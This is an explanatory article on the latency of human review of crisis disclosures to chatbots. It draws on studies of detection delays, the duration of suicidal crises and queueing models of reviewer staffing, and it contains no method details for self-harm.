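# Response latency and human oversight of live conversational AI in a crisis

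## How human review of a live chatbot works and where delay arises

Some people tell chatbots that they are in immediate danger, and several companies now have staff who read these conversations. A program scans messages for signs of danger, and trained reviewers read what it flags and decide whether to alert someone who can help. Response latency is the total time from the message that signals danger to when help reaches the person. Human review can protect the user only if response latency is shorter than the intervention window, which is the time between a detectable signal of danger and the point after which help comes too late.

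The dangers are suicide and serious self-harm, violence to others, domestic violence, and medical emergencies. They develop at different speeds and call for different helpers. Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, told police about a chat in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. A suicidal user may need a friend or a counsellor instead. Most of the research on timing concerns suicide, so the example below does too, and its lessons can be applied to the other dangers only with care.

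### One disclosure, followed by the clock

Daniel, an invented user, lives alone and has spent an hour telling a chatbot about losing his job. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Ghosh, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, and respondents described having no access to a professional or being afraid of burdening others. Daniel has similar reasons, since his therapist has a waiting list and his sister has a new baby. At 23:42 he writes that he is going to kill himself tonight.

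In detection, a classifier estimates the probability that a message signals danger, and it can score Daniel's sentence in under a second. But this company runs its classifier in batches every ten minutes, and the last run was at 23:40, so the message waits until 23:50. Its score exceeds the escalation threshold, the probability above which a conversation goes to a person, and the conversation joins a queue. A reviewer opens it at 00:04. She reads back through the hour to make sure that Daniel is not quoting a lyric or drafting a story, and at 00:08 she judges the danger to be real. At 00:09 the company texts his sister, whom he had named as his contact. Her phone is on silent, so she doesn't notice the text until 00:31. She rings him twice without an answer, then wakes a neighbour with a key, who reaches Daniel at 00:44.

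The batch wait took 8 minutes, the queue 14, reading and judgement 4, and notification 1. The sister took another 22 minutes to notice the notification, and making contact took 13. Response latency is the sum of these stages, 62 minutes. A classifier that ran continuously would have cut it to 54 minutes, while a reviewer who read twice as fast would have saved only 2. The company could truthfully advertise that its staff handle flagged conversations in 18 minutes, counting the queue and the review, but that is less than a third of the time Daniel waited. Even if every stage under the company's control took no time, noticing the notification and making contact would still have taken 35 minutes.

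### Measured delays

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, has measured several of these stages. Its patients can message their care teams about anything from appointments to a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that checks each message against a list of 275 words and phrases, then applies a statistical model to the messages that match. A script ran the model every ten minutes and posted likely crises to a channel that crisis specialists watched. In October 2022 the median message took 8 to 11 minutes to become an alert, depending on the day, and a specialist then dealt with the alert within about a minute. Most of the delay therefore arose in the software, and the ten-minute schedule explains only part of it, because a message that arrives at a random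 moment in the cycle waits five minutes on average.

The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system existed, Cerebral took over nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. The improvement is surely large, though this compares a median with an average, which a few very long waits can inflate. More importantly, Swaminathan and colleagues stopped the clock when a specialist marked the alert as right or wrong, so they did not measure how long the patient then waited to hear from anyone. Cerebral's specialists also had a link to each patient's medical record, whereas the operator of a general chatbot may know little about a user beyond an email address.

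For a general chatbot, the later stages depend on somebody outside the company. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a chain much like Daniel's. An adult user nominates one person, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, with a target of under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but not the chat itself. After that, the company has no further step to take. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns users that the contact may not be able to respond or reach them right away, and that the feature is not an emergency service. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted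 contact* advises a contact who cannot reach the user to try another channel or another trusted person, and to call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. Each failed attempt adds response latency that no company dashboard records.

A prompt alert can also go to the wrong person, such as a parent who is the source of the danger. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment Common Sense Media published in autumn 2026, testers played a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and writes that he will kill her if the chatbot contacts him.

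The same assessment is a rare attempt by outsiders to measure how long the chain takes. Before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, Common Sense Media received two parent alerts on a test account, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, two alerts on another account each arrived within an hour. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted up to an hour, and no alert came. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that identity checks can delay the first linking of a parent's account by several hours. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

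Four alerts are too few to estimate a typical delay, but they show that detection can be the longest stage, even though the computation takes a second. An outsider cannot tell whether the three-day alert sat in a queue or whether the detector missed the first disclosures and flagged a later one. In the second case, the delay lasted until the user said something the system recognised. If no alert is ever sent, the response latency is unbounded. The alerts that arrived after the launch did not state when the conversation took place, so a parent could not know whether the danger was minutes or days old.

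### What each form of oversight can change

Daniel's reviewer was doing asynchronous review, which means she read his flagged conversation while it continued without her. Daniel would have seen an intervention sooner under either of two other arrangements.

An in-line safeguard is an automated step that acts before or together with the chatbot's next reply. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, built one into a coaching chatbot that its clients use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model writes the coach's reply while a second independently checks the client's message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. If the second model finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays the number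 of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and notifies the client's therapist. For milder concerns, it asks how the client is doing, for instance whether they feel safe at home. With such a safeguard, Daniel would have seen a crisis line number at 23:42. He would still have had to call it himself, since an in-line safeguard changes only what appears on the screen. Notifying the therapist starts the same slow stages as before, because the therapist may also be asleep.

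A system that acts immediately will sometimes act on mistakes. Scult and colleagues report that their system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations. Clinicians who read the conversations afterwards noticed the pattern, and the company adjusted its thresholds. Because only the therapist can restore a paused client's access, a false alarm late at night could leave the client without the tool until morning.

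In a live takeover, a person replaces the chatbot while the user is still in the conversation. If Daniel's reviewer had been able to write to him directly at 00:08, she would have skipped the text, the silent phone and the neighbour, which took 36 minutes in all. This would have worked only if he was still at the keyboard 26 minutes after his disclosure. The surest way to shorten that wait is to have someone watching from the start, as one clinical trial did. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to a Google chatbot before an urgent care appointment while a physician followed each conversation through a shared screen. Physicians were to interrupt on any immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, among other criteria, but none needed to.

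The trial shows that live supervision is possible with one doctor per conversation. It provides little evidence about crises, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints. One doctor also could not watch many conversations at once and stay equally alert. Scult and colleagues cite research on vigilance in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

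Asynchronous review has worked well when the material under review can wait. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a chatbot that takes a patient's history but withholds any diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician has reviewed, corrected and approved the case. In 60 scenarios with patient actors, the chatbot outperformed clinicians who worked under the same restriction. The physician could review the case later because the risk lay in the advice, which the patient had not yet received. The danger in Daniel's case is what he may do, and software cannot make him wait for a review.

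An asynchronous reviewer can only send help from outside and improve the system for the next user. At Grow Therapy, the second task is the main one. In many of the lower-quality conversations that clinicians reviewed, the automatic safeguard had already redirected the client, so the clinicians checked whether it had done so properly. Scult and his four co-authors, who all work for the company or have ties to it, do not report how soon therapists open the notices.

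### Why a good detector raises many false alarms

Both asynchronous review and most conceivable live takeovers begin with a detector, which can be judged by its sensitivity (the share of true crises it flags) and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true crises). A detector with low sensitivity misses many people in danger, and one with low positive predictive value sends reviewers mostly false alarms. The two measures can differ widely because positive predictive value depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are true crises.

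In the October 2022 trial of Cerebral's crisis detector, 0.55% of about 102,000 patient messages were true crises. The detector's sensitivity was 97.5% and its positive predictive value was 66%, which together imply that it wrongly flagged only about 0.28% of harmless messages. The table scales these rates to 100,000 messages and shows how the same detector would perform at an invented base rate eleven times lower, as might occur in a general chatbot used mostly for tasks like recipes and homework.

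| Per 100,000 messages | Crises at 0.55% (Cerebral) | Crises at 0.05% (hypothetical) |
|---|---:|---:|
| True crises | 550 | 50 |
| Crises flagged | 536 | 49 |
| Crises missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 276 | 277 |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. False alarms hardly change, because they come from the harmless messages, and nearly all messages are harmless either way. True alarms shrink with the number of crises. With sensitivity $s$, base rate $p$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the relation is

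$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Two in three alerts at Cerebral were real crises, whereas a reviewer of the hypothetical chatbot would open about six or seven conversations to find one. The 66% figure for Cerebral uses a somewhat generous definition of a crisis, since Swaminathan and colleagues included ambiguous messages such as "I need help."

Sensitivity is harder to measure than positive predictive value, because someone reads the flagged cases anyway, while missed crises lie among the messages that nobody flagged. Cerebral counted a crisis as missed only if staff came across it through other channels, and presumed the rest harmless, so its true sensitivity may be lower than 97.5%. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations. If such a sample contains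 no missed crises, the true rate of missed crises is, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by the sample size, or 0.5% of all conversations. At Cerebral's base rate of 0.55%, that result could not rule out a detector that misses most crises.

A second automated check can remove many false alarms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors for risky chatbot replies rather than for users in crisis. A simple model alone had a positive predictive value of about 66%, while a cascade of detectors ending with a language model as judge reached about 97%. But the annotators read only flagged replies, so the study could not measure how many risky replies either version missed. A second check that looks only at flagged cases also cannot recover a crisis that the first detector missed. It can still shorten the queue, because reviewers have to read back through the conversation for every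 false alarm, as they did for Daniel's case. During some of the 14 minutes he waited, reviewers would have been reading the conversations of people who were never in danger.

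## How much time a suicidal crisis leaves for help

Help reached Daniel 62 minutes after his message. Whether that was soon enough depends on the length of the intervention window, which nobody can measure directly. Some researchers interview people who survived a suicide attempt and ask how quickly it came about. Others ask people with suicidal thoughts to rate those thoughts on their phones many times a day.

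### What survivors remember

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. They asked the patients when their current, persisting thoughts of suicide had begun and when they had decided to act. Thirty-nine patients (48%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first of these thoughts and the attempt, and 74% said the same of the time between the decision and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

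In a 2001 study summarised by Harvard's Means Matter in *When?*, Simon and colleagues asked people who had nearly died in a suicide attempt how much time had passed between deciding on it and acting. 24% said less than five minutes, and another 47% said an hour or less. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, put a similar question to roughly 320 people in India and found a median of 30 minutes, with the middle half of answers between 5 minutes and 2 hours. Those who took longer than two hours were more likely to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently, and less likely to have been intoxicated.

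Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), in *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, studied 57 people who had recently attempted suicide. About 40% had gone from decision to attempt in less than five minutes. Their answers formed two clusters, which ScienceAlert described as under five minutes and over three hours. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter*, recorded when suicidal thoughts began in 2,274 emergency patients in Japan. The thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt in 60% of cases, two to seven days before in 22%, and earlier in the rest.

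The table sorts these results by the moment at which each team started the clock.

| Clock starts at | Study | Time elapsed | Share who had made the attempt |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First current thought | Deisenhammer and colleagues | 10 minutes | 48% |
| Onset of suicidal thoughts | Otsuka and colleagues | Same day | 60% |
| Start of the "suicide process" | Kattimani and colleagues | 5 minutes | about 25% |
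| | | 30 minutes | 50% |
| | | 2 hours | 76% |
| Decision | Cáceda and colleagues | 5 minutes | about 40% |
| Decision | Deisenhammer and colleagues | 10 minutes | 74% |
| Decision | Simon and colleagues, in Harvard's Means Matter | 5 minutes | 24% |
| | | 1 hour | 71% |

Even studies that measure time from the decision to attempt suicide disagree. In Austria, about three-quarters of patients had acted within ten minutes, while seven in ten of Simon's participants had acted within an hour. One likely reason is that Simon's participants had nearly died. The slower patients in Austria scored higher on suicidal intent (17.2 on average, against 13.1 for the faster ones), and Deisenhammer and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. The most dangerous attempts may therefore leave more time than the average attempt, though most of Simon's participants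 still acted within an hour.

### Errors in the remembered intervals

The "first current thought" is an imprecise starting point for timing a suicidal crisis. Two-thirds of the Austrian patients had attempted suicide before, so for many of them the thought was hardly new, but the interview question covered only the latest episode.

Memory is another source of error. Deisenhammer and colleagues limited it by interviewing people soon after their attempts, but they warn that people may play down or exaggerate an attempt they have survived. Cáceda and colleagues tested how people judge time, for example by asking them to indicate when 35 seconds had passed. Patients who had contemplated suicide for less than three hours tended to stop too soon, as if time were passing slowly. Someone in that state might remember five minutes as ten, in which case the true intervals would be even shorter than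 the reported ones. This is conjecture, because the researchers tested people after the crisis rather than during it.

The interviews also leave out people who died and people whom someone stopped in time. Leaving out the second group makes crises look shorter than they are, because other people have far more chances to step in during a crisis that lasts a day than during one that lasts ten minutes. Suppose that half of 200 crises are short and half are long, and that friends and family prevent an attempt in 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. A hospital then sees 90 people with short crises and 50 with long ones. Its researchers would report that 64% of crises are short, when only 50% are.

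None of these studies covered chatbots, and people who write to one about suicide may differ from those who tell nobody. In the Austrian interviews, 63 of the 82 patients had been in touch with someone between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by phone, and 16 of them had told that person they wished to die. Contact was almost as common among patients who acted within ten minutes (29 of 39) as among the others (34 of 43), so even a crisis that short often includes a conversation. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to assume that people who reach out take longer to act.

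### Suicidal thoughts measured every ten minutes

In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues relied much less on memory because they asked people about the present moment. For 42 days, they followed 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts, and collected 20,255 responses. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves right now (desire) and to what extent they were actually going to do it (intent). They received five prompts a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On four days a week, up to two of these prompts started an hour of surveys ten minutes apart.

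The estimated duration depended heavily on the spacing of the surveys. Using only the widely spaced surveys, Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe desire, a rating of 8 or more, lasted 9.5 hours on average. With the closely spaced surveys, the estimate was 1.4 hours. For severe intent, the estimate fell from 9.4 hours to 1.2.

Suppose a participant rates her suicidal desire as 9 at noon and again at 18:00, but it drops to 2 at 13:30 and climbs back at 17:00. Two surveys six hours apart make this look like one long episode, whereas frequent surveys would show two shorter ones. The researchers' model estimates how often people leave a severe state, and the average duration is the inverse of that rate, so a rate of 0.5 per hour means the state lasts two hours on average. Surveys miss any departure and return that falls between them, which makes the estimated rate too low and the duration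 too long. The model allowed for uneven gaps between surveys, but it could not recover swings that no survey had caught. Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, likewise warn that prompts several hours apart may hide rapid changes in risk.

Of the 31 participants who ever reported high intent, six did so only during the ten-minute bursts, so the less frequent surveys missed them. The estimated chance of moving from mild to severe desire within an hour was also higher in the closely spaced data, at 29%, than in the widely spaced data, at 9%. A system that checks on a user every few hours could miss such a rise entirely.

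The 1.4-hour figure may be too low, because a participant who answers 8, then 7, then 8 is counted as leaving the severe state and returning to it, although her feelings have barely changed. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs were arbitrary. When they combined all the surveys, severe desire and severe intent each lasted about three hours. Their overall estimate of one to three hours for elevated suicidal thinking is therefore more trustworthy than either extreme.

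They also checked this without a model, by timing separate episodes in participants who seldom had suicidal desire or intent. Elevated desire lasted a median of 1.2 hours, and elevated intent about 50 minutes. But they left out episodes that continued into the night, which would tend to remove the longest ones.

#### Why intent fades faster than desire

A second model estimated how long one rating helps to predict the next. It treats desire and intent as quantities that events push up and that then drift back towards their usual level. Leaving aside the effect of one on the other, the share of a rise that remains after $t$ hours is

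$$e^{-kt},$$

where $k$ is the speed of the return. With an invented value of $k = 1$, only 5% of a rise remains after three hours. With $k = 0.15$, the same 5% remains after 20 hours. These values roughly reproduce what Coppersmith and colleagues found. Intent returned to its usual level quickly, so a rating told them nothing about later intent after two or three hours, while desire remained informative for about 20 hours.

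The desire to die also raised later suicidal intent, most strongly two to three hours afterwards, but intent did not raise desire. A three-hour-old message saying "I'm going to do it" therefore gives a reviewer little evidence of whether the user still intends to act. But the user probably still wants to die, and that desire can raise intent again, so it would be a mistake to close the case because the moment seems to have passed.

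These durations are for suicidal thoughts and do not show how long people take to act. The researchers did not measure suicidal behaviour, and three-quarters of participants most often rated their intent as zero. During a severe two-hour episode, a person could attempt suicide in the fifth minute or not at all. The results do suggest that delaying an attempt can help, because someone who gets through the next few hours will often be past the peak.

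### The dispute over impulsive attempts

Short intervals have encouraged the belief that many people attempt suicide on impulse. *Eight 'truths' about suicide*, a clinical article from 2024, still divides deaths into those that appear impulsive and those that appear premeditated. The distinction matters for chatbots because if an attempt truly has no buildup, earlier conversations contain nothing to detect.

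*Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior* (Anestis, Soberay and colleagues, 2014) argues that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive" because it is too frightening and physically distressing to attempt without forethought. The paper combined earlier studies and found only a small relationship between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. That finding supports the argument less than it may seem to, because a cautious person can also make a sudden decision. In the Austrian study, patients who acted within ten minutes were no more impulsive by temperament than the rest.

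Anestis and colleagues have better support for their claim that researchers have not adequately measured the impulsiveness of attempts. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee, in *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters*, note that there is no standard way to assess an impulsive attempt. They separate how long a person thought about suicide beforehand, how much he planned, and how quickly he decided. A person can score high on one of these and low on another.

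Asking people whether they had a plan doesn't settle whether they did any planning. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, surveyed people who had thought about suicide but never acted on it. Among the 176 who said they had never made a plan, 65% had thought of a method, and 29% of those who answered a further question about preparations had made some. Earlier questions can also affect people's answers. In *Are suicide attempters more impulsive than suicide ideators?*, Millner, Lee and colleagues found that, on several scales, people who had recently attempted suicide rated themselves as more impulsive than people who had only thought about it, but only if they had answered questions about suicide first. Recalling the attempt may have led them to conclude that they were impulsive.

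Longer interviews show that a quick decision can follow years of preparation. Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The forever decision*, spoke to 27 people in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide in the past year. They had typically chosen a method six years earlier, yet the decision to act was often abrupt and followed an event such as an argument. About a quarter had gone from suicidal thoughts to an attempt within a week, and two people within 30 minutes. One woman, who had long had a plan ready, decided to act after a disappointing test result, an hour before her attempt. She wondered whether that counted as impulsive. Most participants had attempted suicide more than once and many had volunteered through social media, so they may have planned more than people who attempt suicide generally do.

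The best evidence for sudden attempts comes from people who had recently denied any suicidal thoughts. For *I didn't wake up in the morning*, Whiteside, Angerhofer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 American patients who had attempted suicide within the two months after answering "not at all" to a question about such thoughts. Eighteen said they had decided and acted in under 15 minutes. Twenty-four had not woken up that day intending to die. In the minutes before the attempt, many felt overwhelmed and did not think of contacting anyone.

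Because Whiteside and colleagues chose people who had reported no suicidal thoughts, their results cannot show how common such attempts are. These patients still described weeks or months of strain from work, pain, illness or family conflict. Some had briefly thought that their families would be better off without them but had not considered this serious enough to mention. Twelve of the 15 people in *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) also described a sudden decision, but the inner conflict before it had lasted from hours to years. The researchers caution that people who die may decide less suddenly than people who survive.

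The two sides partly measure different things. The final decision often takes minutes, but the strain, the suicidal thoughts and sometimes the preparations begin much earlier. Anestis and colleagues overstate their case, at least about the decision itself, if "rarely if ever" includes the people Whiteside interviewed. But a ten-minute interval doesn't show that there were no warning signs the week before.

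### Why there is no single deadline

The interviews measure something other than the intervention window, which begins with a signal that someone else could detect. A private thought or decision gives no such signal. Nor does the window always close when an attempt begins. Family members found 12 of the 15 Iranian patients and took them to hospital, and most of the Dutch participants survived because they called for help or someone intervened. The window therefore has three parts:

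$$W = L + D + R.$$

$L$ is the time from the first detectable signal to the decision to attempt suicide, $D$ is the time from the decision to the attempt, and $R$ is the time after the attempt begins during which help can still save the person. $L$ is negative if the signal comes after the decision. $R$ may be hours or almost zero.

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot on Tuesday at 22:00 that her family would be better off without her. She decides to kill herself on Friday at 22:00, tells the chatbot so at 22:05, and makes an attempt at 22:10. If we ignore $R$, a detector that recognises Tuesday's remark leaves a window of three days and ten minutes, over 800 times as long as the five minutes left by one that recognises only Friday's explicit statement.

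Early signals may well reach a general chatbot, because people talk to it on ordinary days as well as in a crisis. In *Clarifying the Pathway to Suicide* (Millner, 2015), people who had attempted suicide reported taking the vast majority of their planning steps in the two weeks before the attempt, and most in the last 12 hours. Some of those steps could appear in a conversation. About 40% of the Japanese patients in Otsuka's study had begun to think about suicide before the day of the attempt, which also leaves room for early detection. A participant in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults*, a British study of students, described "months of build-up" before attempts that happened when an opportunity arose.

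Most people who say that their family would be better off without them will not attempt suicide that week, so a detector that flags every such early sign will have a low positive predictive value. Even a correct flag doesn't show when the danger will become acute. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann et al., 2024) describes a period of wavering that can tip suddenly and unpredictably into imminent risk. Such a remark may justify a careful conversation or a call from a friend the next day, but it would be a poor reason to send someone to the user's door that night.

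Other people give no early signal. Whiteside and colleagues cite a study of 132 psychiatric patients who died by suicide within 30 days of an assessment. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts, and half of those who denied them died within 48 hours. None of Whiteside's own 26 patients had told anyone they intended to attempt suicide, and only four had told friends or family about suicidal thoughts. People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a clinician, but these studies did not test that. If someone writes nothing until after the decision, the lead time is negative and the time left for help can be shorter than the intervals in the table.

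However, a person can sometimes still be reached after deciding to attempt suicide. Seven of the 15 Iranian patients were still torn during the attempt. Some of the Dutch participants described a tunnel vision that broke when something unexpected happened, such as a smartwatch vibrating because a friend was calling. A chatbot's next message may or may not have a similar effect, since it doesn't come from a friend and a person who has been typing to a chatbot for an hour expects a reply.

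Windows therefore range from less than a minute to weeks, and a company cannot know which kind a given user has. What it can ask is what share of windows are still open when help arrives. If response latency is $t$, that share is

$$S(t) = P(W > t).$$

The share falls as $t$ grows, and the faster it falls at a given time, the more each minute saved around then helps. In the clusters that Cáceda and colleagues found, many people acted within five minutes and many others after more than three hours. If windows followed that pattern, cutting response latency from 62 minutes to 54, as a continuous classifier would have done for Daniel, would help few people, because most short windows would already have closed and most long ones would still be open. But nearly half of Simon's participants acted between five minutes and an hour after deciding, so saving eight minutes within that hour could matter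 a good deal.

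## What queueing theory says about waiting for a reviewer

Daniel's case waited 14 minutes before a reviewer opened it. On another night, the same staff might have opened it at once or left it for an hour, because the wait depends on how many other conversations the software flags. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes how. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang founded it in the early twentieth century to work out how many lines and operators a telephone exchange needed, and call centres still plan their staffing with formulas named after him.

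### Why a slightly busier team is much slower

The standard model of a staffed queue, M/M/c, uses the average number of conversations the software flags per hour ($\lambda$), the number of reviewers ($c$), and the average number of cases each reviewer can finish per hour ($\mu$). In this model, flags arrive independently, reviewers take the oldest case first, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Together, the reviewers can finish $c\mu$ cases per hour, so their utilisation, the share of their working time that incoming cases take up, is $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$. If utilisation reaches 100%, the queue grows without limit.

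Cases also wait when utilisation is well below 100%, because flags sometimes come close together. The Erlang C formula gives the probability $C$ that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^n}{n!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of reviewers that the work keeps busy on average. How long a case then waits depends on the team's spare capacity, $c\mu - \lambda$:

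$$P(\text{wait} > t) = C\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}.$$

Averaged over all cases, including those that a reviewer opens at once, the wait is $C/(c\mu-\lambda)$.

Suppose five reviewers each take an average of six minutes per case. One reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour, so all five can finish 50.

| | 5 reviewers, 40 flags an hour | 5 reviewers, 48 flags an hour | 6 reviewers, 48 flags an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
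| Utilisation | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| Chance of having to wait | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| Mean wait | 3.3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Chance of waiting over 10 minutes | 10% | 65% | 7% |

When flags increase by 20%, from 40 to 48 an hour, the mean wait becomes eight times as long because spare capacity falls from ten cases an hour to two. The share of cases with a wait of 14 minutes or more, like Daniel's, would rise from 5% to 57%. Adding a sixth reviewer would reverse the increase in waits. A manager who looks only at utilisation would see the team with the longest waits as the most efficient of the three.

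Large teams can work closer to their limit without long waits. Fifty reviewers with 480 flags an hour also have a utilisation of 96%, but their mean wait is about two minutes, because all fifty are rarely stuck on long cases at once. A company with a billion users could have a team this large, but it would lose the advantage if it split its reviewers by language or country, or kept only a few on duty at night.

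The service chooses how many conversations to flag, since a lower escalation threshold sends more of them to the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models online platforms where software decides which posts people should review and in what order, and those decisions determine the delay. For the same reason, *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) sets the number of moderators and the amount of automatic filtering together. The operators of a new service also don't yet know how often the chatbot succeeds or how fast the staff work. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies a customer service platform that must keep its human queues stable while it is still learning both.

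The same reviewers handle false alarms and real crises. At the 66% positive predictive value Cerebral measured, about 16 of 48 hourly flags would be false alarms. A second automated check that removed half of these false alarms and no real crises would bring the load back to 40 flags an hour and cut the mean wait from 27 minutes to about 3.

### How often a review finishes in time

Whether a three-minute wait is short enough depends on the intervention window. The simplest assumption is that windows close at a constant rate $\theta$ per hour. A window then lasts $1/\theta$ hours on average, and the chance that it closes in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been open. After $t$ hours, a share $e^{-\theta t}$ of windows are still open.

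Let $Q$ be the time a case spends in the queue, $V$ the time the review takes, and $W$ the length of the window. If these are independent, the probability that the review finishes before the window closes is

$$P(Q+V<W) = E\!\left[e^{-\theta Q}\right]\,E\!\left[e^{-\theta V}\right].$$

A case goes straight to a reviewer with probability $1-C$, and then the queue costs nothing. With probability $C$ it has to wait, and the wait is exponential with rate $c\mu-\lambda$, so the window survives it with probability $(c\mu-\lambda)/(c\mu-\lambda+\theta)$. By the same reasoning, the window survives the review itself with probability $\mu/(\mu+\theta)$. Putting these together gives

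$$P(\text{review finished in time}) = \left[1-\frac{C\theta}{c\mu-\lambda+\theta}\right]\frac{\mu}{\mu+\theta}.$$

For a mean window of 30 minutes, $\theta = 2$. At 40 flags an hour, the bracket is $1 - 0.554 \times 2/12 = 0.908$ and the last factor is $10/12$, so reviewers finish 76% of cases in time. The table compares this result with those for other windows, for the busier team, and for a service in which every review finishes exactly an hour after the flag.

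| Mean window | 40 flags an hour | 48 flags an hour | Fixed one-hour delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 20% | under 1% |
| 30 minutes | 76% | 46% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 78% | 61% |

The last column is relevant because OpenAI aims to complete its trusted contact reviews in under an hour. A team that took 59 minutes over every case would meet that target but be too late for about six in seven users with a mean window of 30 minutes. With a mean window of ten minutes, even a team so large that no case waited for a reviewer would finish only 63% of reviews in time, because six minutes of reading is long compared with the window.

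Daniel waited another 36 minutes for help after the reviewer reached her decision. A fixed delay of $d$ hours after the review multiplies the share of people reached in time by $e^{-\theta d}$. With a mean window of 30 minutes, a 36-minute delay reduces that share from 76% to 23% with six reviewers, and from 46% to 14% with five. The sixth reviewer would then save about nine more people in a hundred rather than thirty. A company whose alerts go unread for half an hour may therefore gain more from a second contact than from a faster queue.

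#### What changes when windows are not exponential

The measured durations of suicidal crises don't follow an exponential distribution. The survivors Kattimani and colleagues interviewed reported a median of 30 minutes, with the middle half of answers between 5 minutes and 2 hours. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the middle half between about 12 minutes and 1 hour. Very short and very long crises are both more common than that distribution predicts. There is little reason to expect intervention windows to vary less, though they are not quite the same as crisis durations.

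This spread makes an average misleading. Suppose that half of all windows last five minutes on average and the other half three hours, roughly like the two clusters that Cáceda and colleagues found. The overall average is about 92 minutes. A company that put this average into the formula would expect to finish 91% of reviews in time at 40 flags an hour. It would actually finish 63% in time, because it would meet 95% of the long windows but only 32% of the short ones. The long windows raise the average without giving reviewers any more time in the short ones.

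### Who gains and who loses when software reorders the queue

A company can also shorten the wait for the most urgent cases by reviewing them first. Hospitals already do this with medical scans. Software looks for signs of problems such as a blocked artery in the brain and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's list. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) calculated how much time such software saves. They were all at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

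In one example, a single radiologist takes ten minutes per image and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease. The software flags 95% of the patients who have it and 11% of those who don't, and the radiologist interrupts the current reading when a flagged image arrives. Without the software, images wait 40 minutes on average. With it, the model's formulas give average waits of about 2 minutes for flagged images and about 49 minutes for the rest.

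The average wait over all images is still 40 minutes, because the radiologist works no faster than before. Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average. (The paper's text gives the saving as about an hour, but its chart and formulas give 36 minutes.) Patients whom the software did not flag wait longer as a result. They include the one in twenty patients with the disease whom it missed, who wait nine minutes longer than they would without the software.

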